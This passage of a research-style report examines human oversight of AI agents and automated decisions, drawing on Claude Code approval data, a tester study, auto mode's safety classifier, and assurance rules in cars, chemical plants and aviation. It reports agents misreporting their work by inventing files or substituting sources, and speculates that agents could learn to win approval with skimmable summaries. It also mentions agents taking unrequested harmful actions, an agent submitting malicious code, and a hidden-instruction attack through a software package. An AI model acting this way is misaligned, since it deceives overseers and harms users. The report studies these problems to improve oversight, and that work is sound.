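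Reviewers also tend to rely on the agent's own account of its work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by inventing files or substituting other sources for ones they could not reach. They also cite a study of experienced developers who assumed an agent would follow its plan. For the most important actions, a reviewer needs the raw log or some other record that the agent did not write.

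### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the role that the user plays. They illustrate each role with the same agent and the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy:

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user does | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when asked | Plans and directs the work | User finds reports, agent summarises them |
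| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan and can take over any task | Agent reads the literature, user analyses the data |
| Consultant | Leads the planning and the work | Gives feedback, but may have no way to take over | User suggests topics to explore further |
| Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Supplies passwords, approves or rejects | User confirms the report's format |
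| Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the logs and can only switch the agent off | Agent delivers a finished report |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose the role and the agent's ability does not dictate it. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run alone on simple tasks. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five roles to grade risk, with stricter controls for more autonomous agents.

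Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how much help an agent needs by running it alone on a set of tasks, then adding approvals, advice and finally hands-on work until it succeeds often enough. This shows how much human involvement the agent needs to succeed, but safety may require more. For example, an agent could finish every task alone and still delete files it should have kept.

An approver is involved only in the actions that need approval, so safety depends heavily on which actions those are. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent could reliably recognise them. They also point out that an agent that can take risky actions after a simple approval may be about as dangerous as one that needs no approval.

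Some parts of AI research and development are becoming automated but people remain involved, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). That could describe any of the first four roles, so it doesn't show how closely anyone checks the work. For at least some software teams, the bottleneck in shipping software has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it, according to Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google's Office of the CTO.

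### What people do when they must approve everything

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, unless the user had changed the settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and the company's August 2026 figure was 97 percent. By contrast, users rejected 39 percent of plans.

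A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped checking, because most commands are harmless. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and had one permission request in each session replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Anthropic also ran its automated check on the same commands. The published counts give this table:

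| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89 percent. Adding the testers' approval to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands, or 5 percent of those the check missed. The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An agent that takes 200 actions a day would reach that point a quarter of the way through the day.

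The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so developers might do better on real projects. Anthropic also sells the product that the study favours. But the gap is so large that approving every command looks like a poor safeguard even if real developers catch several times as many as the testers did.

Many users avoid approval requests. In June 2026, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules that let Claude Code run some commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

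In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people move from approving actions to watching the work and stepping in, but acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

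The agent can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Code stopped at the right moments.

### Choosing the actions that need approval

Suppose the invented screening service gives an agent its office work. Before launch, the designers list the kinds of action the agent can take and ask whether someone could undo each one before it did harm, how many people or systems it would reach, and what an error would cost. The answers might look like this:

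| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Cost of an error | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter | Yes | The agent's own workspace | Low | None beyond the log |
| Move an appointment | Yes, if someone notices in time | One patient | Moderate | Automated check |
| Send a batch of result letters | No | Hundreds of patients | High | A clerk approves |
| Delete old scans | No | Hundreds of patients | High | A clerk approves |
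| Change the agent's own permissions | Yes | Every later action | High | The office manager approves |

The last row shows why reversibility is not enough by itself. Someone could reset the permissions in seconds, but the agent might already have used them. Any kind of action missing from the list should go to a person until the designers have classified it.

If the agent takes 200 actions a day and a clerk spends 20 seconds approving each one, the job takes about 67 minutes. If ten of those actions are irreversible, the clerk spends only 200 seconds on them in total. Examining only those ten for three minutes each would take 30 minutes. Ten may be a cautious assumption, since Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, which would be one or two a day. However, an AI model made that estimate, and it often could not tell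 what happened outside the interface.

With the shorter list, nobody checks the other 190 actions before they take effect. The clerk will find some errors too late to undo them, perhaps when a patient arrives for an appointment that the agent has moved. The clerk also loses track of how the agent got to each request. If the agent filtered the patient list wrongly an hour earlier, every letter in the batch may read well and still go to the wrong person. The approval screen should therefore show the letters, where the patient list came from, and how many letters the service would normally send.

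Whether the clerk should review only irreversible actions depends on the catch rates and on how much more harm irreversible errors do. Suppose one action in 100 is wrong. Over 100 working days, the agent makes 190 reversible errors and 10 irreversible ones. A clerk who reviews every action and catches 15 percent of errors stops about 28.5 reversible errors and 1.5 irreversible ones. A clerk who reviews only the irreversible actions and catches 60 percent of errors stops six irreversible ones. The shorter list therefore prevents 4.5 more irreversible errors but lets through 28.5 more reversible ones. Even before counting the time it saves the clerk, the shorter list is better if an irreversible error does more than about six times as much harm as a reversible one.

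Designers can also shorten the list by making more actions reversible. The service could hold outgoing letters for an hour, or move old scans to an archive for 90 days before deleting them.

Another natural point for approval is when an agent's work enters a system that other people use. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a human reviewer stopped a malicious code change that an AI agent had submitted to a real software project.

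### Letting software approve the low-risk actions

The table's option between free action and human approval is an automated check. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. The agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files within the project, because developers keep earlier versions and can undo the edits. A separate AI model checks almost everything else, including most commands and web requests, before it takes effect.

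This model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decisions. When the model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, approvals go back to the user.

Anthropic tested an early version of the check on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, and it blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. These misses are a good reason to ask the user directly before an irreversible action.

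Anthropic later reviewed real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Anthropic did not randomly assign sessions to the two modes, so the two groups may have involved different work.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the tester study still got through. He wants more independent evidence, particularly about attacks that hide instructions in what the agent reads. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running its tests, using a tool that secretly steals data, and each command would look ordinary. Willison would rather keep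 agents away from data and tools that could do harm. For the screening service, that might mean giving the agent names and addresses but no medical images. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agent design weakens the abilities people need to oversee agents. People who leave the work to an agent get less practice at it and lose track of what the agent has done, which makes the next approval request harder to judge. In 1983, Bainbridge made much the same point about industrial operators.

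The newer part of the argument is that developers may train an agent to win approval if they treat a user's approval as a sign that it did well. Tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so agents could learn to write more of them, and users would then check even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not claim to have observed it in a deployed agent.

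Some of their remedies change the agent's interface. The clerk could record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what the approval assumes. The agent could group related actions so that the clerk reviews a finished piece of work. Other remedies are up to the employer, such as breaks, rotating staff between tasks, and regular practice at the work without AI. The person who approves an action should not benefit from it going ahead. Employers could track how review times change or plant known errors, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data. They recommend combining several remedies but did not test them on agents.

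The best reply is that people do not need to supervise every step. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The tester study supports the point about approving every action. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since their own remedies include automated checks and limits on what an agent may do without approval. But they doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because search engine users judge results, while agent users must authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. Better logs and explanations would help only if users still had the skill and attention to use them.

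It is still unclear whether someone who no longer follows every step can judge the few that reach them. Interruption rates don't measure this ability, because they leave out the times when a user should have interrupted and did not. The screening service could test its clerk by planting one faulty request a week among the real ones, with software that blocks the request even if the clerk approves it. Fifty results a year would be enough to reveal a large decline in the clerk's catch rate, but not a small one.

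## Weigh the reasons for keeping a person in the decision

Suppose the screening service tests the clerk who approves its letters by planting errors for a year, and the clerk catches almost none. If the clerk is there only to stop errors, the service should find a better check. But a patient might feel that a person should decide before a letter about cancer goes out, or that somebody must be accountable for what it says. A lower error rate would not address either concern.

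Some arguments for and against keeping a person in the decision are about whether fewer people come to harm, so measurements can overturn them. Others are about rights and responsibility, and making the AI more accurate does not settle them. Many public statements mix the two kinds, which makes it hard to tell what evidence would change anyone's mind.

### Unfamiliar cases

A person may notice that a new case is unlike any of the past cases an AI system learned from. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from 1980, when computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the mistake only by comparing different warning systems.

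People can also do badly in unfamiliar situations. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off backup pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the uranium core melted. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) quotes a journalist who said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout.

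The people who checked the missile warning had several sources to compare, while the reactor operators relied on a misleading one. A person is therefore a better safeguard against the unexpected if they have information that does not come from the AI. The screening service could test this by comparing how radiologists and the AI handle scans from outside the AI's operating domain, such as those from a new type of machine. If software can reliably recognise such scans and pass them to a radiologist, the risk of unfamiliar cases does not justify having a person read the rest.

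Staying in practice for such cases is a good reason for radiologists to keep reading scans, but they may not need to read all of them. The service could have them read one scan in ten without AI and test their unaided accuracy every six months. If their accuracy held steady, preserving their skill would not justify involving them in the other nine.

### One flaw repeated many times

Suppose ten radiologists each read a tenth of the service's scans, and one of them cannot see a type of tumour that accounts for 50 of the year's 1,000 cancers. About five patients would wrongly get an all-clear, compared with all 50 if a single AI with the same blind spot read every scan alone.

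Similar failures could spread between organisations. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record the concerns of members from banks, technology companies and universities. Some warned that several firms that depend on the same services could fail together, even if their AI models differ. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a senior Bank of England official, adds that trading agents that react alike to the same event could worsen market swings.

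Putting a person in every decision may not break the pattern, because people share biases too. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence that American judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same computer-generated risk score. This is a reason for oversight at more than one level, as Gaube and colleagues recommend, with someone who watches the overall results and can stop the system. But stopping it can also do harm. Members of the Bank of England's consortium gave the example of an emergency switch that shuts down a faulty system but also holds up payments across the financial system.

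The screening service could compare the two safeguards by replaying a month of old scans through a copy of the AI that misses one type of tumour. It would count how many patients got a wrong result before the radiologists noticed a pattern, and how many before a manager watching the totals noticed one.

### When the person makes the result worse

In the three-arm experiments, people tended to make the result worse when the AI was stronger. Green describes similar problems in government. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, so more people stayed in jail. London police who checked the matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they really were.

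Some overrides are justified. Green also cites a study of an algorithm for child-welfare cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of its errors. A judge may also have good reasons that the risk score leaves out. A three-arm test can show whether overrides help in cancer screening, where later records show who was ill. This is harder to test in pretrial detention, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

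Green's larger objection is that weak review makes a bad system look acceptable. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by an algorithm, but an official who approves everything can satisfy that rule. Others let officials depart from the algorithm, but officials often use that discretion badly. The rest call for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it. Green argues that officials should improve or stop using an algorithm they would trust only with frequent human overrides.

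Green accepts that human review can probably be improved somewhat, for example by having people record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's. But agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it. Green would therefore require an agency to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that any human oversight works, and to win public approval, before using the algorithm. A measured catch rate is the sort of evidence the agency would need.

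Review also takes time, and delay can harm people. Suppose the screening service has enough radiologists to read scans for only 80,000 of the 100,000 people who need screening:

| Arrangement | People screened | Diseased people found |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist and AI together, finding 95% of disease | 80,000 | 760 of 1,000 |
| AI alone, finding 90% | 100,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Radiologist and AI for 80,000, AI alone for the rest | 100,000 | 940 of 1,000 |

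Requiring a radiologist for every scan gives each screened patient a better chance of a correct result but finds the fewest cancers overall. The mixed arrangement finds the most, so a fair comparison has to include it. The service would also have to count false alarms and consider whether it could hire more radiologists.

### When checking means redoing the work

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, make a more basic objection, using policing as their example. They think human review works for narrow AI, which does one defined task. A facial recognition system gives a match score with a known error rate, and an officer adds information that the system lacks. But general-purpose AI, such as a language model, can write the whole analysis that the officer would otherwise write, and to find an error in it, the officer has to work out the right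 analysis anyway. Relins and Birks call human review "incoherent" for many of these tasks because thorough checking uses up the time the AI was supposed to save.

This is truer of some tasks than others, since some work is much easier to check than to do. Suppose an officer needs 60 minutes to read a case file and summarise it, and an AI drafts a summary in one minute. If a 20-minute check finds enough of the errors, the AI saves 39 minutes. If the officer has to reread the file to notice that the draft leaves out a witness, the check might take 50 minutes, and the AI then saves only nine.

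Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can measure the quality of such summaries, because there is no agreed standard for a good one. They also cite research in which AI-written programs passed automatic tests but were often still unfit for use. But a police force could learn a lot without a complete standard. It could take some summaries, remove facts that everyone agrees are essential, and record how long officers need to find a given share of the omissions.

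Even if the objection is right, it does not justify letting the AI work unchecked. Relins and Birks want police forces to use narrow tools where they can, and to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is evidence for each task. They also reject the compromise of checking only high-stakes work, because a routine incident summary can become critical later, when a supervisor reads it to decide whether someone vulnerable needs protection.

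### How much authority an AI should have

Pilots and their regulator disagree about whether an AI should have any authority of its own. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an aviation trade article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants people to remain "the sole decision-making authority". It warns against rules that might give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) would instead grant authority gradually, with requirements that depend on how much authority a system has and how dangerous its failure would be. At first, EASA would also limit how critical an AI's job could be and would not let safety-related systems keep learning in service.

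The pilots' position combines both kinds of argument. Good enough evidence could answer their objection to giving AI authority "at the current level of technological maturity", but not their view that people should "always" keep ultimate responsibility. Pilots have a stake in keeping their jobs, but also in safety, because they are among the first to die if a shared system fails.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues oppose developing fully autonomous agents, by which they mean systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. This definition is narrower than the one in this report and would exclude the eye-screening program. They compared benefits and risks for 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency, and found that risks to people grow as users give up control. Their most specific argument is about security. If developers choose all the code an agent can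 run, they can block it from contacting outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code may find a route they did not foresee.

The 2025 paper by Mitchell and colleagues acknowledges that some researchers expect highly capable autonomous AI to help with problems such as climate change and hunger, but argues that people should keep some control of even these systems. The paper reviews published claims and examples but does not measure how often agents with different amounts of freedom cause harm.

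Coding agents now routinely write and run code. The paper's objection applies to them only if their limits fail, which testers can investigate by trying to get an agent to break out. If the limits hold, the security argument gives little reason to have a person approve each step.

### Who answers for the decision

When a decision harms someone, a person should be able to explain it, accept blame if they were at fault, and help repair the harm. An AI system cannot take the blame, so keeping a person in each decision seems to guarantee that somebody will.

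Elish objects that this may be the wrong person to blame. In a car, the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. After Three Mile Island, the press blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters and the operators had been working from misleading information in the control room. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver faced possible manslaughter charges.

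Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the police investigation. So did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

The operators in these cases may share some of the blame. The Detroit detective, for example, could have investigated further. A fair inquiry would establish what the person could see, how long they had, and whether they were free to refuse. It could also give the same case to other trained people. If nine out of ten make the same mistake, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the job.

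Financial regulators increasingly focus on the people who run the whole process. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop. Breeden says relying on a human in the loop for everything AI agents do "is unlikely to be realistic".

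The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 consultation suggests having a person approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, as with some health insurance claims. For other uses, it lists alternatives such as having a person step in when the AI's confidence is low, or setting limits in advance. Firms and individuals stay accountable even if machines do most of the monitoring. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports a later call for firms to set clear, risk-based rules for when an agent must ask for approval.

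This approach puts responsibility on people with the power to change the system, but it leaves a gap. Existing British rules make senior managers at financial firms answer for the areas they run. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, thinks those rules do not "provide a full answer" when AI replaces human decisions. A manager can answer for how a firm chose, tested and monitored an AI, but if a well-tested system then treats one customer unreasonably, it is less clear what the manager did wrong.

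### What an organisation owes the people it decides about

Someone who loses welfare benefits may feel entitled to a decision by a person who can consider circumstances that no rule anticipated. Green agrees that some decisions need this kind of discretion, and cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. But discretion also lets officials treat similar people differently, and equal treatment is something citizens can fairly demand too. Green thinks a general right to a human decision may be unwise, and proposes matching the human role to the decision:

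| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is less trustworthy | Mostly or only people, with an algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| Algorithm is more trustworthy | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with an algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Calculating a pension from a fixed formula belongs in the left column of the table, and deciding whether to take a child from its parents belongs in the right column. A more accurate algorithm can move a decision down the table but not from right to left, so a welfare agency with an excellent algorithm would still have to decide how much discretion its claimants deserve.

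Courts can struggle to use a risk score while leaving the decision to the judge. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, but raises the concerns that worried the court if it does.

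An alternative is to let the AI decide and give people a way to contest the result. The FSB lists this separately from having a person approve each decision, and gives the example of a customer appealing an AI's refusal of a loan. It costs less than human review of every case. However, Green notes that the harm has already happened by the time someone appeals, and that many people lack the knowledge or means to do so. An agency can check whether its appeals process works by measuring how many eligible people use it, how long they wait and how often they win.

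### Decisions to use force

Killing is the hardest case for the view that an organisation can be accountable without a person in each decision. Suppose soldiers on a mission would kill 20 civilians by mistake, and a weapon that selects its own targets would kill 10. Judged by outcomes alone, the weapon is the better choice. The objection is that nobody judged whether each of those 10 people should die. The commander sent the weapon into the area but did not choose its targets, and the engineers knew nothing about the people it would meet.

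*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) cites work on both sides of this debate, including a moral case for such weapons and an article about human dignity. A defender of the weapon could say that the commander is responsible for using it, just as they would be for an artillery strike that goes astray. An opponent could reply that this makes the commander responsible for accepting a risk, not for deciding to kill a particular person.

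Adding an operator who approves each target does not necessarily answer the opponent. If the operator has five seconds and sees only what the weapon's sensors show, they may be there only to take the blame. Green notes that the principle of "meaningful human control" over weapons has wide support, but there is no agreement about what it requires. Exercises with false targets could show how often operators recognise and stop a wrongful attack, but not whether a person must make the decision to kill. Someone who believes a person must, even when the weapon makes fewer mistakes, also has to justify the ten extra civilian deaths.

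## Set the assurance level when a person shares the work

A manufacturer that keeps a person involved may hope to need less evidence about the machine, because the person can correct some of its failures. Safety engineers call this taking credit for the person. The practice is much older than today's AI, and the rules about how much credit engineers can take and what they must show first differ between cars, chemical plants and aircraft.

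### Cars: how easily the driver can prevent harm

Engineers who follow ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, grade each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that may well be fatal). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. E4 typically means more than 10 percent of operating time. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and reflects how easily the driver, or anyone else at risk, could avoid the harm:

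| Class | Share of drivers who can usually avoid the harm |
|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the most demanding. A hazard with a zero on any scale needs no level. For other hazards, engineers can find the level by adding the three numbers. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Lower totals call only for ordinary quality management.

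Suppose a steering assistant could wrongly pull a car out of its lane on a motorway. A crash at that speed could easily kill, and cars spend much of their time on motorways, so the hazard gets the highest severity and exposure. The level then depends on what the driver can do:

| Arrangement | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak steering motor that any driver can overpower | 3 | 4 | 1 | B |
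| Strong motor that wrenches the wheel away | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| Weak motor, no driver | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| Weak motor, no driver, walking pace only | 1 | 4 | 3 | B |

Removing the driver moves the weak motor from level B to level D, although the motor is the same. Some road users might get out of the way, but few engineers would count on 90 percent of them doing so. The manufacturer can return to level B by restricting the car to walking pace, because a crash would then do much less harm. It could instead keep the speed and add a second system that detects bad steering and stops the car. ISO 26262 allows engineers to meet a level D requirement with two sufficiently independent parts, each built to level B, so the second system in effect replaces the driver.

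Level D requires stricter methods throughout development. Its usual target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one in 100 million hours, compared with one in 10 million at level B. That tenfold improvement may not make up for the loss of a good driver. If a level B system fails once in 10 million hours and drivers prevent harm in 99 percent of failures, harm occurs once in a billion hours. A level D system that fails once in 100 million hours, with no driver to correct it, causes harm ten times as often. These targets are benchmarks rather than predictions, and the stricter methods also remove design errors, but a higher level alone does not prove that the driverless version is as safe.

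The controllability class also needs evidence. The European car industry's code of practice for driver assistance suggests that 20 test drivers per scenario can give a basic indication of controllability. If all 20 cope, engineers can be 95 percent confident that at least 86 percent of similar drivers would. To show with the same confidence that at least 99 percent would cope, they would need 299 drivers and no failures. A C1 rating therefore usually depends partly on engineering judgement, such as a calculation that the motor is too weak to overpower any driver.

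Engineers normally assume a driver who is fit to drive, holds a licence and pays due attention. That is reasonable for someone who is steering, but someone who has watched a reliable assistant steer for two hours may react late, even when the motor is weak. If the share of drivers who would correct the steering fell from 99 to 80 percent, 20 times as many failures would end in harm, and the hazard would belong at level D.

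ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions, but an AI that mistakes a solid object for an empty bag may be working exactly as its developers built it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards. Engineers who use it still consider whether people could control the outcome, but they do not assign a level from A to D.

### Chemical plants: a tenfold credit, with conditions

Chemical engineers often quantify how much a person reduces risk. In *layer-of-protection analysis*, they multiply how often something goes wrong by the chance that each safeguard fails. They commonly assume that an operator responding to an alarm fails at least one time in ten, so the operator reduces the risk tenfold at most.

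Suppose the pressure control on a reactor vessel fails once every five years, and a relief valve then prevents a rupture 99 times in 100. Without further safeguards, the vessel would rupture about once in 500 years. If the company will accept one rupture in 100,000 years, it needs to cut the risk by another factor of 200. It can share that between an operator and an automatic shutdown:

| Credit for the operator | Reduction the shutdown must supply | Grade of shutdown |
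|---|---|---|
| None | 200-fold | Safety integrity level 2 (100- to 1,000-fold) |
| Tenfold | 20-fold | Safety integrity level 1 (10- to 100-fold) |
| Hundredfold | Twofold | Below level 1 |

A tenfold credit lets the company install equipment one grade lower, and a hundredfold credit would let it do without a graded shutdown. The company therefore has a strong incentive to overrate the operator, which is a good reason to cap the credit. Suppose the company takes the tenfold credit and installs a shutdown that provides exactly the 20-fold reduction, but the operator responds correctly only half the time. The vessel would then rupture about once in 20,000 years, five times as often as the company accepted.

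Even the tenfold credit has conditions. The versions in use differ in detail, but they usually include these, and a person who reviews an AI's work can easily fail them:

| Condition | At the vessel | How an AI reviewer could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| The warning does not depend on whatever failed | The alarm has its own pressure sensor | The AI that misses a tumour also decides which scans people see |
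| There is enough time | The vessel takes 30 minutes to reach a dangerous pressure | The reviewer has five seconds per scan |
| Someone is always there and free to act | The plant staffs the control room day and night | One clerk faces 200 requests a day |
| The response is clear and practised | Operators follow a written procedure and hold regular drills | Reviewers almost never meet a known error |
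| The response works | The operator closes a valve that the failed control does not use | The letters have already gone out |
| Someone checks the safeguard | Managers test the alarm and keep records | Nobody measures the catch rate |

The first condition is especially hard to meet with AI. An alarm alerts the operator at the vessel to a problem, but a radiologist who reviews cleared scans has to find the problem without an alert.

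A tenfold reduction corresponds to a catch rate of 90 percent. A reviewer who catches a share *c* of errors divides the number that get through by 1/(1 − *c*). A catch rate of 80 percent therefore gives a fivefold credit, and one of 30 percent gives about 1.4. The testers who caught 13.6 percent of an AI agent's dangerous commands would get only about 1.2. Tenfold is the maximum for a reviewer who meets the conditions, and a company that enters it for every reviewer is misusing the method.

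### Aviation: EASA's levels of AI

EASA, the European aviation regulator, asks two separate questions about an AI system: how much authority it has, and how much harm its failure could do. The answer to the first is its *AI level*. EASA defined Levels 1A to 3B in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which it published in March 2024. Its current scheme also has a Level 0 for AI that works in the background. The levels are as follows, with examples mostly from Issue 02:

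| Level | What the AI does | Authority of the user | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Not applicable | Processes sensor data in the background |
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information for a user | Full | Predicts how fast an aircraft will climb |
| 1B | Helps the user choose what to do | Full | Suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
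| 2A | Carries out decisions under the user's direction | Full | Lands the aircraft, while the pilot can still abort |
| 2B | Makes and carries out some decisions under supervision | Partial | Acts as a virtual co-pilot and shares tasks with the pilot |
| 3A | Makes and carries out decisions, with a person as a safeguard | Limited, after an alert | Flies a fleet of drones, any of which an operator can stop |
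| 3B | Makes and carries out decisions without supervision | None | Flies a drone with no user involved |

EASA uses "authority" to mean the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. Four boundaries between the levels matter most. A Level 1 system has a direct user, unlike a Level 0 system. The user makes every decision at Level 1, but from Level 2 the AI can select and carry out actions. Unlike a 2A system, a 2B system takes over some authority, shares a picture of the situation with the user, and can renegotiate who does what in real time. The user can step in on any decision or action at both 2A and 2B, but at 3A they can override the AI only where safety or security requires it.

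The last boundary also affects who is responsible. EASA thinks existing accountability arrangements still work at Levels 1 and 2, because the user keeps full oversight, but it expects to have to reconsider them at Level 3.

The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 is less clear than it looks in the table. EASA describes Level 1 as leaving all actions to the user, but a note in the same paper allows some automatic actions at Level 1 without affecting the classification. EASA assigns Level 2A to an assistant that configures an aircraft for landing after the pilot has made the decision. A manufacturer with a similar product could argue for either level. EASA's rule for doubtful cases is to assume the higher one.

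A system with several functions is classified at the highest level any of them reaches. If a virtual co-pilot sometimes makes its own decisions and sometimes only gives advice, it is a 2B system throughout. This prevents a manufacturer from using the advice-only mode to avoid providing evidence about the decision-making mode. However, EASA warns against dividing a system into very small functions, because some of them would look unsupervised even though the pilot was never meant to supervise them separately.

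### How the evidence grows with authority and harm

EASA's second question leads to an assurance level. For aircraft this is usually a *development assurance level*, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D, where the effects would be minor. Air traffic services use software assurance levels, which run from 1 down to 4.

Chapter D of Issue 02 sets out which of the document's many objectives apply. The assurance level determines how strictly the manufacturer must meet each one. At the strictest grade, the manufacturer must meet the objective "with independence", which in aviation generally means that someone other than the developer does the checking. At the middle grade it must meet the objective, and at the lowest it can choose whether to. The AI level determines which objectives apply. Some start at 1A, others at 1B or 2A, and some apply only at 2B. A system that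 moves to a higher AI level therefore keeps all its objectives and may gain new ones.

Many of the objectives concern how people and AI work together. Explanations must help users judge whether a decision is appropriate. Under one objective, the AI should be able to detect a user's poor decisions in an emergency and help. Under another, it should be able to accept a change in who does which task. Manufacturers must also assess whether users will lose skills, and plan training to prevent this. When an AI replaces one of two people who checked each other's work, EASA wants the new procedures to be at least as effective as the old ones. So giving a person a role in the system adds work for the manufacturer, though it may also save some.

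The two scales are largely independent, and EASA points out that even a 1A system could be safety-critical. Suppose an AI only predicts how fast aircraft will climb, and a controller makes every decision. A wrong prediction could still lead the controller to put two aircraft on a collision course. EASA's approach doesn't automatically lower the assurance level because a person makes the decision, whereas under ISO 26262 a driver's ability to intervene lowers the level directly.

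Crews can still affect the assurance level indirectly, because when engineers judge how bad a failure would be, they consider what the crew could do. Under AMC 25.1309, long-standing guidance for large aircraft, engineers who rely on crew action should check that the crew would get a warning, recognise it, and have a reasonable chance of responding correctly in time.

### Why EASA keeps AI out of the most critical functions

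For now, EASA intends to accept AI only in less critical roles. In Issue 02, it rules out AI components at development assurance levels A and B, and at software assurance levels 1 and 2 in air traffic services. For unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, it will accept only the lowest level on each scale. It cites limited operational experience and a lack of accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives.

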